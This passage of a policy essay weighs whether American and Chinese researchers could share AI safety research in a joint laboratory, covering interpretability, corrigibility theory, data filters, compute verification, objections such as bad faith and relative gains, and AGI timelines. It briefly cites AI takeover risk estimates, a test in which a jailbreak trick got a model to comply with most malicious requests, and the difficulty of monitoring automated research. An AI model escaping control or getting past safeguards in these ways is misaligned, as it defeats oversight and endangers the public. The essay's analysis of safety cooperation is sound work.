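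Interpretability may affect capabilities less than new training methods do. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents a method for reading and adjusting the concepts inside a model. It argues that the method doesn't broadly improve general capabilities because it changes the model's behaviour but not the underlying model. The researchers are assessing their own work, though, and engineers might still use a better understanding of a model's mistakes to build a stronger one. A method that can strengthen a model's refusals could presumably also weaken them, so some results would need care before publication.

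The usefulness of interpretability is less certain. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* finds it unclear how much practical value interpretability adds to simpler methods, although some leading developers use it in their alignment tests and to monitor running models. Joint work could help settle that question, and could start with open models at little risk.

Alignment theory would be even safer to share. One of its questions is whether a powerful AI system could have goals of its own and still let people change them or switch it off, a property called corrigibility. Mathematicians can study this without secret models or expensive computers, and others can check their proofs. But for these same reasons, researchers in Beijing and Boston can already write papers on it together by email. A joint institution could offer them salaries and long visits, but theory alone wouldn't justify a large laboratory.

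New training methods, such as RLHF and scalable oversight, are the hardest to share. Scalable oversight aims to let people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones, but the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* warns that developers could also use it to build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. Research on training methods may include some of the most important safety work, so its poor rating is a problem for the view that rivals can share the work that matters most. They might still share tests of whether a method works while leaving the method itself to companies.

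Data filters look more promising. It is harder to get detailed instructions for making a biological weapon out of a model that has never read them. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* describes an experiment in which filtering made an open model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the dangerous material as safeguards added after training did. This is especially relevant to China, whose leading companies release many open models. But partners would need to be careful with the filters themselves, because a precise list of dangerous passages could guide someone looking for them, and a dishonest partner could add terms that remove useful science from the other side's data. Neither problem is serious for filters that remove child abuse images, where the main need is common standards.

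A government or company may also use a successful alignment method for bad ends, a risk that the four categories don't really cover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling AI behaviour in fine detail may make AI less likely to escape control but more useful to someone planning a catastrophe. It treats the net effect as an empirical question. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, but argues against stopping the research because badly aligned systems already hurt people and more autonomous ones could do much more damage.

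This would be awkward for a laboratory with American and Chinese members, whose governments disagree about what people should be free to say. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that technical papers on alignment briefly assess possible misuse. It also suggests looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving the operator such fine control. A joint laboratory could reasonably prefer those methods, since they would leave its members less to disagree about.

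### What American and Chinese researchers already share

American and Chinese safety researchers already write papers together, but the data on this are limited. Bucknall and colleagues took their co-authorship figures, which end in 2022, from the Emerging Technology Observatory's Country Activity Tracker. This database counts a paper once for each foreign country where its authors' institutions are based, so a paper with both Chinese and British co-authors counts for both countries. The figures don't show which subjects the researchers worked on together, or whether they would have been willing to share an unpublished model.

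The meetings in Singapore provide newer evidence. Contributors to the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A second meeting in May 2026 drew people from 13 countries. Its contributors included staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, none of which appear on the 2025 list. Staff of these Chinese companies joined during a year when relations between the US and Chinese governments over AI were often bad. But agreeing on priorities is much easier than running experiments together, and the 2025 contributors took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

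Both statements identify "areas of mutual interest", and both compare these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing to sell aircraft. The 2025 statement lists:

- thresholds that define when a risk becomes unacceptable;
- warnings that a new system could help criminals;
- records of serious AI incidents;
- lessons about which ways of managing risk work and which fail.

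It also mentions some verification mechanisms in general terms. The 2026 statement is more specific, naming chips and related hardware that could confirm whether a country is keeping an agreement. It adds shared data filters, the safety of open models, and common standards for AI agents.

The definition of an area of mutual interest also changed slightly. In 2025 it was an area where developers would find it in their own interest to share widely, and a year later it was one where collaborating carried "minimal downside risks". The newer definition is easier to meet, since a company may see little danger in sharing a filter and still not bother. A joint institution would therefore have to show that the work is worth its members' time.

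The Singapore statements don't independently support Bucknall and colleagues' conclusions, because both cite their paper on this point and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped produce all three documents. But the statements do add Chinese participation. The committee that steered the 2026 statement included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, who all work at Chinese institutions. Their involvement makes it less likely that the list reflects only Western ideas of what is safe to share, though none of them can speak for China's security agencies.

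### The demand for verification tools

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet.

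Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number of signatures later rose to 1,171. John Schulman, chief scientist of the American company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for pacing AI voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

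The statement calls for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. It doesn't mention China or specify the tools, and an effort by the United States and a few allies would fit its wording. But Chinese developers are only months behind, so an arrangement to pace all frontier development would have to include them, and each side would want proof that the other was complying. That makes verification research the most natural subject for a joint laboratory. It's relatively safe to share, and the people who build the most advanced models have in effect said that they need it.

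The tools are at different stages of development. Chips with suitable security features could reliably report who is running what, where, and at what scale. A related technique, confidential computing, prevents a data centre's owner from seeing what a customer runs there without the customer's consent. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* says that researchers still have to make such mechanisms efficient and build them into computing centres, the same two tasks named in the 2025 statement. Bucknall and colleagues add that the devices must resist physical tampering, and that spot checks on chip shipments could serve as a backup.

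Other methods are less mature or easier to defeat. Researchers are working on audits whose results outsiders can confirm, and on ways to check which data a developer trained a model on. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, can't yet give strong assurances about how the most advanced models will behave. Developers can watermark AI-generated pictures and text, but people can often remove the watermarks.

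Automated research inside companies may be the hardest thing to verify, and it is what worries the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Developers often use their best models internally first, with no outside oversight. According to the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, the field still lacks even basic measures of how far AI has taken over research, such as how the work is divided between people and machines. The *Consensus* suggests secure systems for reporting internal uses above some legal threshold to outside authorities, and warns that ignorance about such uses could hinder international agreements.

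Meters on chips would resolve only part of this question. A company might run the same number of chips at full power all year, first to serve customers and later to run thousands of AI agents that design its next model. The meters would show the same total computing power in both cases. To tell them apart, an inspector would need some information about what the chips were doing, but customers' conversations and the company's research plans would have to stay private. A joint team could start working on this problem with open models and simulated customers, so neither side would need to share secrets.

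## The case for keeping safety research national or allied

Some American strategists would refuse on principle to work with a rival, even on a harmless experiment with an open model. They would rather keep safety research at home or share it only with allies. Choosing projects carefully won't answer all of their arguments, because most don't depend on leaks or sabotage. Many Chinese officials and scholars are just as suspicious of American motives.

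### Bad faith

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the bluntest case against working with China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They believe China supports international controls on AI because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China is behind, so it benefits from anything that slows everyone else down.

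This argument assumes that Beijing would break the rules, that Washington would keep them, and that nobody could reliably detect violations. To argue that Beijing would cheat, Dodge and Hochberg cite China's record on trade agreements, along with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They also point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see.

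The Cold War doesn't clearly support keeping safety research national or allied. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) reviews the period, including the treaties that limited nuclear arsenals and tests, and concludes that the United States and China need a new détente based on AI arms control. Ferguson and those who distrust such agreements could both be partly right, since the Soviet Union may have cheated on some treaties that still made war less likely.

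The argument about arms control applies only partly to research. The honest side loses from a treaty if the other secretly breaks it, but joint research doesn't require either side to stop building anything. If Chinese companies ignored a jointly developed safety test, American companies would still have the test and would have given up only their share of the cost.

Other kinds of bad faith would still be a problem. A member could send mediocre staff, keep its best findings to itself and read everyone else's. It could slow its rivals if developers had to wait for the laboratory's approval before releasing a model, so the laboratory shouldn't have that power. A member could also learn skills that have other uses. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in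 weapons programmes. (According to a note at the end of their paper, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part containing this example, and they edited it.) The comparison is worrying for a laboratory that would train people to run very large models, but much less so for one that publishes tests.

Verification is a special case because researchers can investigate one of the objections to it. Tools for checking an agreement would be nearly useless if Beijing would never honour one. But Dodge and Hochberg also say that effective verification of AI is impossible. If a joint team spent three years trying and failing to build a meter that neither side could fool, Dodge and Hochberg would have far better evidence for that claim than they have now.

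### Relative gains

A government concerned about relative gains may turn down a project that benefits it because the project would benefit its rival more. Suppose a joint project is worth 3 points to the United States and 5 to China. An American government that cared only about its own gain would accept. If it also subtracted a penalty of *k* for each point by which China gained more, it would value the project at 3 − 2*k* and refuse if *k* were greater than 1.5. If China gained 4 points instead of 5, it would refuse only if *k* were greater than 3. If both countries gained equally, it would accept whatever the value of *k*.

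Concern about relative gains prevents cooperation when the benefits are very unequal, or when governments care a great deal about who is ahead. They care most when a small advantage could become a large military one. On 13 September 2026 Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Taken literally, this gives relative gains so much weight that almost any project that helped China more would be unacceptable. A lower risk of a disaster that would hurt both countries is easier to accept, because neither can turn it into power over the other.

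The leading country usually has more to lose from sharing research, because its rival has more to learn. But the follower has its own objection to cooperating. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal. Joint research should be easier for Beijing to accept than a deal on pace, because it doesn't lock either country into its current position.

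Sharing safety research probably wouldn't help China catch up much, if the people most determined to preserve the American lead are right about where it comes from. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry, cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A published method for testing models wouldn't make up for a shortage of that size.

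Dario Amodei said something similar in an interview with ChinaTalk, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He argued for tighter chip controls but said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which include interpretability and ways of supervising more capable systems. He was talking about published methods and much weaker models, but his answer suggests that even a strong supporter of containment may not object to sharing some alignment research.

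Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to distillation and to loopholes in the chip controls. If that is correct, a joint laboratory that let Chinese researchers query the newest American model millions of times could considerably narrow the gap between the two countries. Concern about relative gains is therefore a good reason to keep the newest closed models and unpublished training methods out of joint research, but not a reason to avoid studying open models together.

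### The lead as time for safety

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei also argued that America's lead makes AI safer. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the countries were level, it would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China might use them to dominate. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months and warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel more pressure to skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team likewise takes more care when it is further ahead.

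On this view, helping China catch up leaves American developers less time for testing. But the argument works only if the American lead is long enough to be useful, and in 2026 it was about four to eight months. A six-month delay would use up most or all of that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger. The current lead is shorter than that, and a two-year delay would use up even the longest lead Anthropic hopes for. His plan therefore includes trying to coordinate with China.

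Developers would also have to use the lead to work on safety. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to stay ahead too, but they recommend going as fast as possible. American companies shortened their outside testing while they were ahead of China, because they were also competing with each other. Amodei answers that a law can bind all the Western companies at once. But ABC News reported in September that Trump has resisted stronger regulation on the grounds that it could let China overtake the United States, and a lead can't do much for safety if the government treats every precaution as a threat to that lead.

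Even if developers used the lead well, joint research might give them more time than it took away. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and needs six months to make a new system safe.

| Effect of joint research | Lead | Time needed for safety | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 0 |
| Shortens the lead by 1 month, saves 2 months of safety work | 5 months | 4 months | 1 month |
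| Shortens the lead by 2 months, saves 1 month of safety work | 4 months | 5 months | −1 month |

The leader benefits if it gains more time from the research than it loses. Nobody has measured either amount, but by this standard, results that mainly speed up testing look better than results that also make models more capable.

Some safety precautions barely reduce America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. If America could otherwise train a model ten times bigger than China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times bigger. This estimate is a good reply to the claim that any safety rule would hand victory to China, but it doesn't cover a delay of several months.

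Anthropic also defends the American lead by pointing to weak safety practices in China. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about China building the most powerful AI first, but also a reason to share safety methods, because criminals anywhere can use the models that Chinese companies release openly.

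### How the American case looks from China

Chinese critics see a contradiction in asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to hold it back. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-run newspaper Global Times said much the same in an editorial and a long report. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted there, said that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Another researcher, Liu Shaoshan, said that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather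 than an ordinary business.

The critics are right about what Amodei wants. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, again calls for coordination with China on safety and continued export controls. The safety concern isn't necessarily a pretext, since he also wants American companies to slow down, and Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as its employees. But Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors fell further behind, and a Chinese official can't easily tell which motive matters more.

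Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, told ABC News that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could mean while the United States restricts China's access to the best computing power. For a joint laboratory, a fair answer would be to give Chinese and American staff equal access to the same machines. If the Americans used the newest chips and the Chinese had to use older ones, the laboratory would confirm Beijing's doubts about cooperation.

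Chinese academics are often more open to joint work than the official statements suggest. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from a Tsinghua research centre, draws on 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Xiao Qian argues that if both countries treat every advance in AI as zero-sum, safety cooperation will become politically difficult just when they most need it. She asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival. Sun Chenghao thinks mistrust and the difficulty of verification will limit cooperation close to nuclear weapons, but he sees considerable room for it elsewhere. He lists loss of control over advanced AI and the difficulty of interpreting large models among the problems both countries face. These scholars help to run the talks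 they recommend, so they are hardly neutral either.

In the same collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes American policy as an effort to stay a technological generation ahead through data centres and export controls. He notes that China's strategy documents don't use the term AGI, and says that China mainly tries to spread AI through its economy rather than staking everything on building the most capable model. Chinese members of a joint laboratory might therefore see an agenda devoted entirely to AGI as serving American priorities, and ask for more work on the AI that factories and hospitals already use.

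Beijing has its own reasons to care about safety. In its reply to Amodei, the foreign ministry called for all parties to work together on AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Most of the Chinese objections are therefore to the terms of cooperation, not to research itself. Those objections could still keep China out if the terms seemed to require the country to accept second place.

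### Joint research as political cover

A joint laboratory could produce excellent research and still do harm if it helped both governments look responsible while they raced. If an accident alarmed voters and they demanded limits on the most powerful models, a president who opposed limits could point to the laboratory and say that the world's best scientists were already working on the problem. This would make people less safe only if the laboratory relieved pressure that would otherwise have led to real limits.

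In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposal as a chance for China to pose as the architect of global rules while shaping them to its advantage. A Chinese critic could easily accuse Washington of using cooperation as cover too, since it talks to Beijing about risks while promising to win the AI race.

Past cooperation between rivals gives little support to the worry that such cooperation makes dangerous work more acceptable or takes the place of agreed limits. China tested a nuclear device while American weapons scientists were visiting in 1994, but there is no evidence that the visit made the test more acceptable to anyone, or that governments would have agreed on limits if the scientists had stayed home.

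Superficial cooperation may also lead to something better. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create "political space" simply by acknowledging the risks to both countries. Governments that want cover also already have much cheaper ways to get it than a laboratory. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI, and in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

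The laboratory could make itself less useful as cover by refusing to certify any company or model as safe and by stating clearly which dangers its tests would miss. But it couldn't stop politicians from exaggerating its achievements.

### Which objections rule out all joint research

Most of these objections narrow what rivals should do together. Each could rule out joint research altogether, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

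| Objection | Rules out all joint research if | Otherwise argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | A rival could turn even published safety results against its partners | Giving members a veto, or the laboratory power over releases |
| Relative gains | Every useful project helped the rival more, and governments cared mainly about rank | Sharing the newest closed models and unpublished training methods |
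| Lead as time for safety | Every project cost the leader more time than it saved | Research that also makes models more capable |
| Chinese distrust | Beijing decided that no terms were acceptable | Unequal access for Chinese staff |
| Political cover | The laboratory prevented limits that governments would otherwise have adopted | Certifying companies or models as safe |

The first three objections depend on what the researchers study and share, so choosing projects carefully can largely answer them. Political cover is harder to address because uncontroversial research may provide the best cover. Distrust is the most likely of the five to stop a laboratory, since either government can refuse to join, with or without good reasons.

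### An institution for allies only

One compromise is to begin without China. In his September essay, Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries first agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of AI progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says the steps needn't happen strictly in order. His proposal is for an agreement on pace, but a research institution could grow in the same way. Dodge and Hochberg also favour working with allies, mainly to keep chips, software and talent away from China.

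Allies could start faster than a group that included rivals. They wouldn't need exemptions from most chip export controls, and their courts could punish the theft of a model. Companies would probably be more willing to provide their newest systems, so an allied laboratory could study closed models and new training methods that rivals could hardly share with each other. It could also run tests that involve weapons secrets.

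An allied research effort would have more to spend than a purely national one might. Ferguson puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn. Even modest contributions from several allies would exceed that.

Allies don't always trust each other, though. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that the United States brought Japan and the Netherlands into its chip controls against their will, and that as development becomes more secretive, allied governments will know less about how close the leading companies are to AGI. An allied laboratory would still need protection from the most powerful ally.

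Leaving China out would do the most harm if China built AGI anyway. Chinese developers could use whatever the allies had published, so open publication would preserve much of the benefit of including China. But if the allies kept their best safety methods secret to protect their lead, a Chinese AGI would lack them, and an accident with it could harm people in every allied country. The Cairo Review argues that no set of safeguards will win worldwide acceptance without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. That seems especially true of verification, which works only if both sides trust the tools.

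An excluded power might also try to stop the others. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers a case where China expects the United States alone to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would then expect to lose nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he estimates a roughly 60% chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months through cyberattacks, sabotage or, much less probably, military strikes. Together these estimates imply about a 42% chance of such attacks. He also doubts that the United States could reassure China by promising restraint, because little would make it keep the promise once it had superintelligence.

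These are one researcher's guesses, and China would be reacting to the American project, not to an allied safety laboratory. But the laboratory would do little to calm China. Chinese scientists in a joint institution could see firsthand how seriously the Americans took safety, instead of having to rely on published papers and spies. Delaney recommends more verification research whether or not one wants the United States to race ahead, and the allies would miss their Chinese colleagues most in that research.

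Adding China later could be difficult. By then the allies would have chosen the rules, the director and the research agenda, and the laboratory might hold secrets that Chinese scientists could not see. IIASA avoided this problem because the Soviet Union helped to write its charter. If admitting China took five years and AGI arrived in three, the institution would still include only allies when AGI arrived.

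## Long-term research when AI advances within months

Even a laboratory that included China from the start could be too late, because AGI might arrive before the laboratory produced any results. This risk is greatest for long-horizon research, which takes five to twenty years to produce results and needs funding throughout. If a government funds such work today, the results would arrive between 2031 and 2046.

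### Problems that may need that long

Alignment theory is the most open-ended area of this research, because nobody can plan when they will prove that a very capable system would let people correct it or switch it off. Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*.

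With a science of evaluation, developers would know what a test result predicts about how a system will behave once people use it. To build one, researchers would have to make predictions and compare them with several years of real incidents. Even the best-known measure of AI progress, the "time horizon" published by the American AI-testing non-profit METR, is still hard to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

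Tamper-resistant verification hardware is slow to develop because engineers have to design a device, let other people attack it, manufacture it and install it in data centres in both the United States and China. If they find a flaw late, they could have to manufacture the device again. Trust between research communities may take longest to build. American and Chinese nuclear scientists needed almost twenty years to get from their first visits to joint projects.

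Companies have even less reason to pay for public goods when the results might arrive several product generations later. Governments also have trouble waiting for results. An eight-year project that started now would have to last through two American presidential elections and four congressional elections. Wallsten (2026) notes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, lost its original mission within 18 months, and that many university centres and think tanks depend on short-term grants.

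Wallsten proposes an institute with about 14 resident scholars, a budget of $12 million a year and an endowment that its donors can't take back. It would study how to govern AI, so it wouldn't need access to companies' models. Wallsten's example is the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation founded in 1948. Over about 15 years, its researchers and their associates developed the basic ideas of nuclear strategy, such as deterrence. An institute for technical safety research would cost more because it would also need computers and models.

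### AGI could arrive first

Fifteen years looks very long beside the latest measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that continued for three years, the time horizon would double ten times, to nearly 14 years of full-time human work. A trend may well bend before then, but three years is also how long a joint laboratory might need just to open. (CERN took about four, and ITER took 21.)

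Uncertainty about the exact time horizons gives the laboratory little extra time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, while the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by that factor in just over four months.

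OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had just reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. A laboratory that took three years to open would open 21 months after the 2028 date.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect even faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They changed their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI.

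Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). He has put the risk at about 10% within a year, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and near 50% within three years if the companies take no proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026). He also told Patel that, without a slowdown, AI had a one-in-three chance of becoming powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is presumably higher than his 10% estimate because it concerns what AI could do, rather than an actual takeover.

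These forecasts could overestimate the pace of progress. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, published a scenario called AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But they have since moved their forecasts earlier. In three months, Kokotajlo's central date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

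The strongest evidence for slower progress comes from work inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) measures the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. A projection from benchmark scores put this at 26.7 hours in September. Naam's figure from OpenAI's records of its own research is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Real research is messier than a benchmark, where a computer can usually check the answer.

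A 133-fold gap is only about seven doublings, so at METR's rate real work would catch up in just over two years. Naam also finds that from June to October the tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI lengthened far more slowly than projected, so the delay could be much longer. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI and may be ahead of it. On this evidence, it would be rash to build a laboratory that is useful only if AGI takes ten more years, and just as rash to plan only for 2027.

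### If progress slows, and after AGI arrives

Long-horizon research becomes more valuable if something delays the most dangerous systems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Automated researchers could run short of computing power for their experiments. Safety researchers might then have several years between the first automated researcher and superintelligence.

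Governments could also create the delay. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an internationally coordinated halt until developers can justify going on, and say that the necessary understanding might take decades of dedicated research. A joint laboratory would be an obvious place to do that work. Some slowdown is more likely now than when they wrote. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

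But rivals could trust a halt only if verification tools were ready when it began, so those tools must be developed beforehand, even if much of alignment theory can wait. A slowdown wouldn't automatically help safety research. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power that a set of training experiments used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the difference went to other models. An agreement to slow down could reserve some of the freed computing power for safety work, but only through an explicit provision.

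Research that finishes after AGI arrives can still be useful. RAND began its work on nuclear strategy after the bomb had been built, and its ideas were useful because the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons for decades. The United States and China would similarly need ways to check each other's AI systems after both had AGI. Such research won't help if an AI system has already taken control. And if AGI can do a decade of alignment research in a few weeks, much of what the laboratory wrote beforehand will be obsolete. Working meters in data centres, and engineers on both sides who trust them, would probably remain the most useful.

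### Whether AI could speed up the research

OpenAI hopes that automated research will help to solve alignment. Christiano likewise says the current plan for superintelligence relies on AI systems solving alignment themselves during a period of very rapid progress. If they can, five years of safety research might take months, and the objection about timing would be much weaker. Kahn calls Pachocki's version of this argument circular, since the proposed response to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

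So far, AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

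*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. This is discouraging for the use of AI to develop a science of evaluation. Alignment theory may benefit more where researchers can state a problem as mathematics, because AI improves fastest on work that a computer can check. AI can do much less to build Chinese officials' trust in American engineers.

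Suppose a five-year project needs three years for coding, experiments and analysis, and two years for manufacturing and negotiation. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the project takes 2.3 years. A laboratory that needed three years to open would then take longer to set up than to complete the project.

The same AI also speeds up the developers, so the laboratory needs tools nearly as good as theirs. It would have trouble getting them, because developers can be secretive even about how much AI speeds up their own research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see a lot of internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that won't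 publish a description of its research tools is unlikely to lend them to a laboratory with staff from a rival country.

The laboratory could buy access to released models, but heavy use is expensive. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October, at list prices. At the October rate, AI for 100 researchers working 250 days a year would cost $60 million, six times CAISI's budget. American companies' restrictions on use in China could also leave the Chinese staff with weaker research AI than their American colleagues have.

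The laboratory could avoid those restrictions by running open models on its own computers. But the Chinese models lag by seven months on average, which is about two doublings at METR's rate, so the laboratory's AI would handle tasks roughly a quarter as long. The laboratory would also need chips. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Singapore is otherwise an attractive neutral host, but a laboratory there could have been unable to get new chips.

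Some useful preparation doesn't need the strongest AI. Barnett and Scher ask what "ready-to-go research" an American national project should give AI systems once they can automate safety work. A joint laboratory could answer the same question for several countries. It could define the problems precisely, decide what would count as a solution, and practise finding errors in AI-written proofs and experiments. If a developer then granted the laboratory access to its strongest AI for a few months, the researchers would already know what to ask.

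### An illustration of the timing

How much a late start matters depends on the timing of the decisive period, when developers and governments make choices about AGI that are hard to reverse. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

A hypothetical large laboratory takes three years to open and five more to deliver results worth 100 points, which count only if they arrive before the decisive period. Its expected value is 10 points if there is a 10% chance that the period comes more than eight years from now, 30 points if the chance is 30%, and 60 points if it is 60%.

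A small programme opens in six months and delivers results two years from now, but they are worth only 25 points. If the decisive period has the same chance of beginning each year until it begins, the chance that it begins after two years is the fourth root of the chance that it begins after eight. Chances of 10%, 30% and 60% that it begins after eight years therefore correspond to chances of 56%, 74% and 88% that it begins after two.

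In the last column of the table, the small programme grows into the large laboratory. The remaining 75 points arrive after six years instead of eight, because the staff, rules and first tests already exist.

| Chance that the decisive period comes after eight years | Large laboratory | Small programme alone | Small programme that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14 | 27 |
| 30% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
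| 60% | 60 | 22 | 73 |

The small programme alone is better than the large laboratory only in the top row, where time is shortest. The programme that grows is best in every row. Even if it saved the laboratory no time and the last 75 points took eight years, it would still be best, scoring 22, 41 and 67. Its advantage comes mostly from finishing something early.

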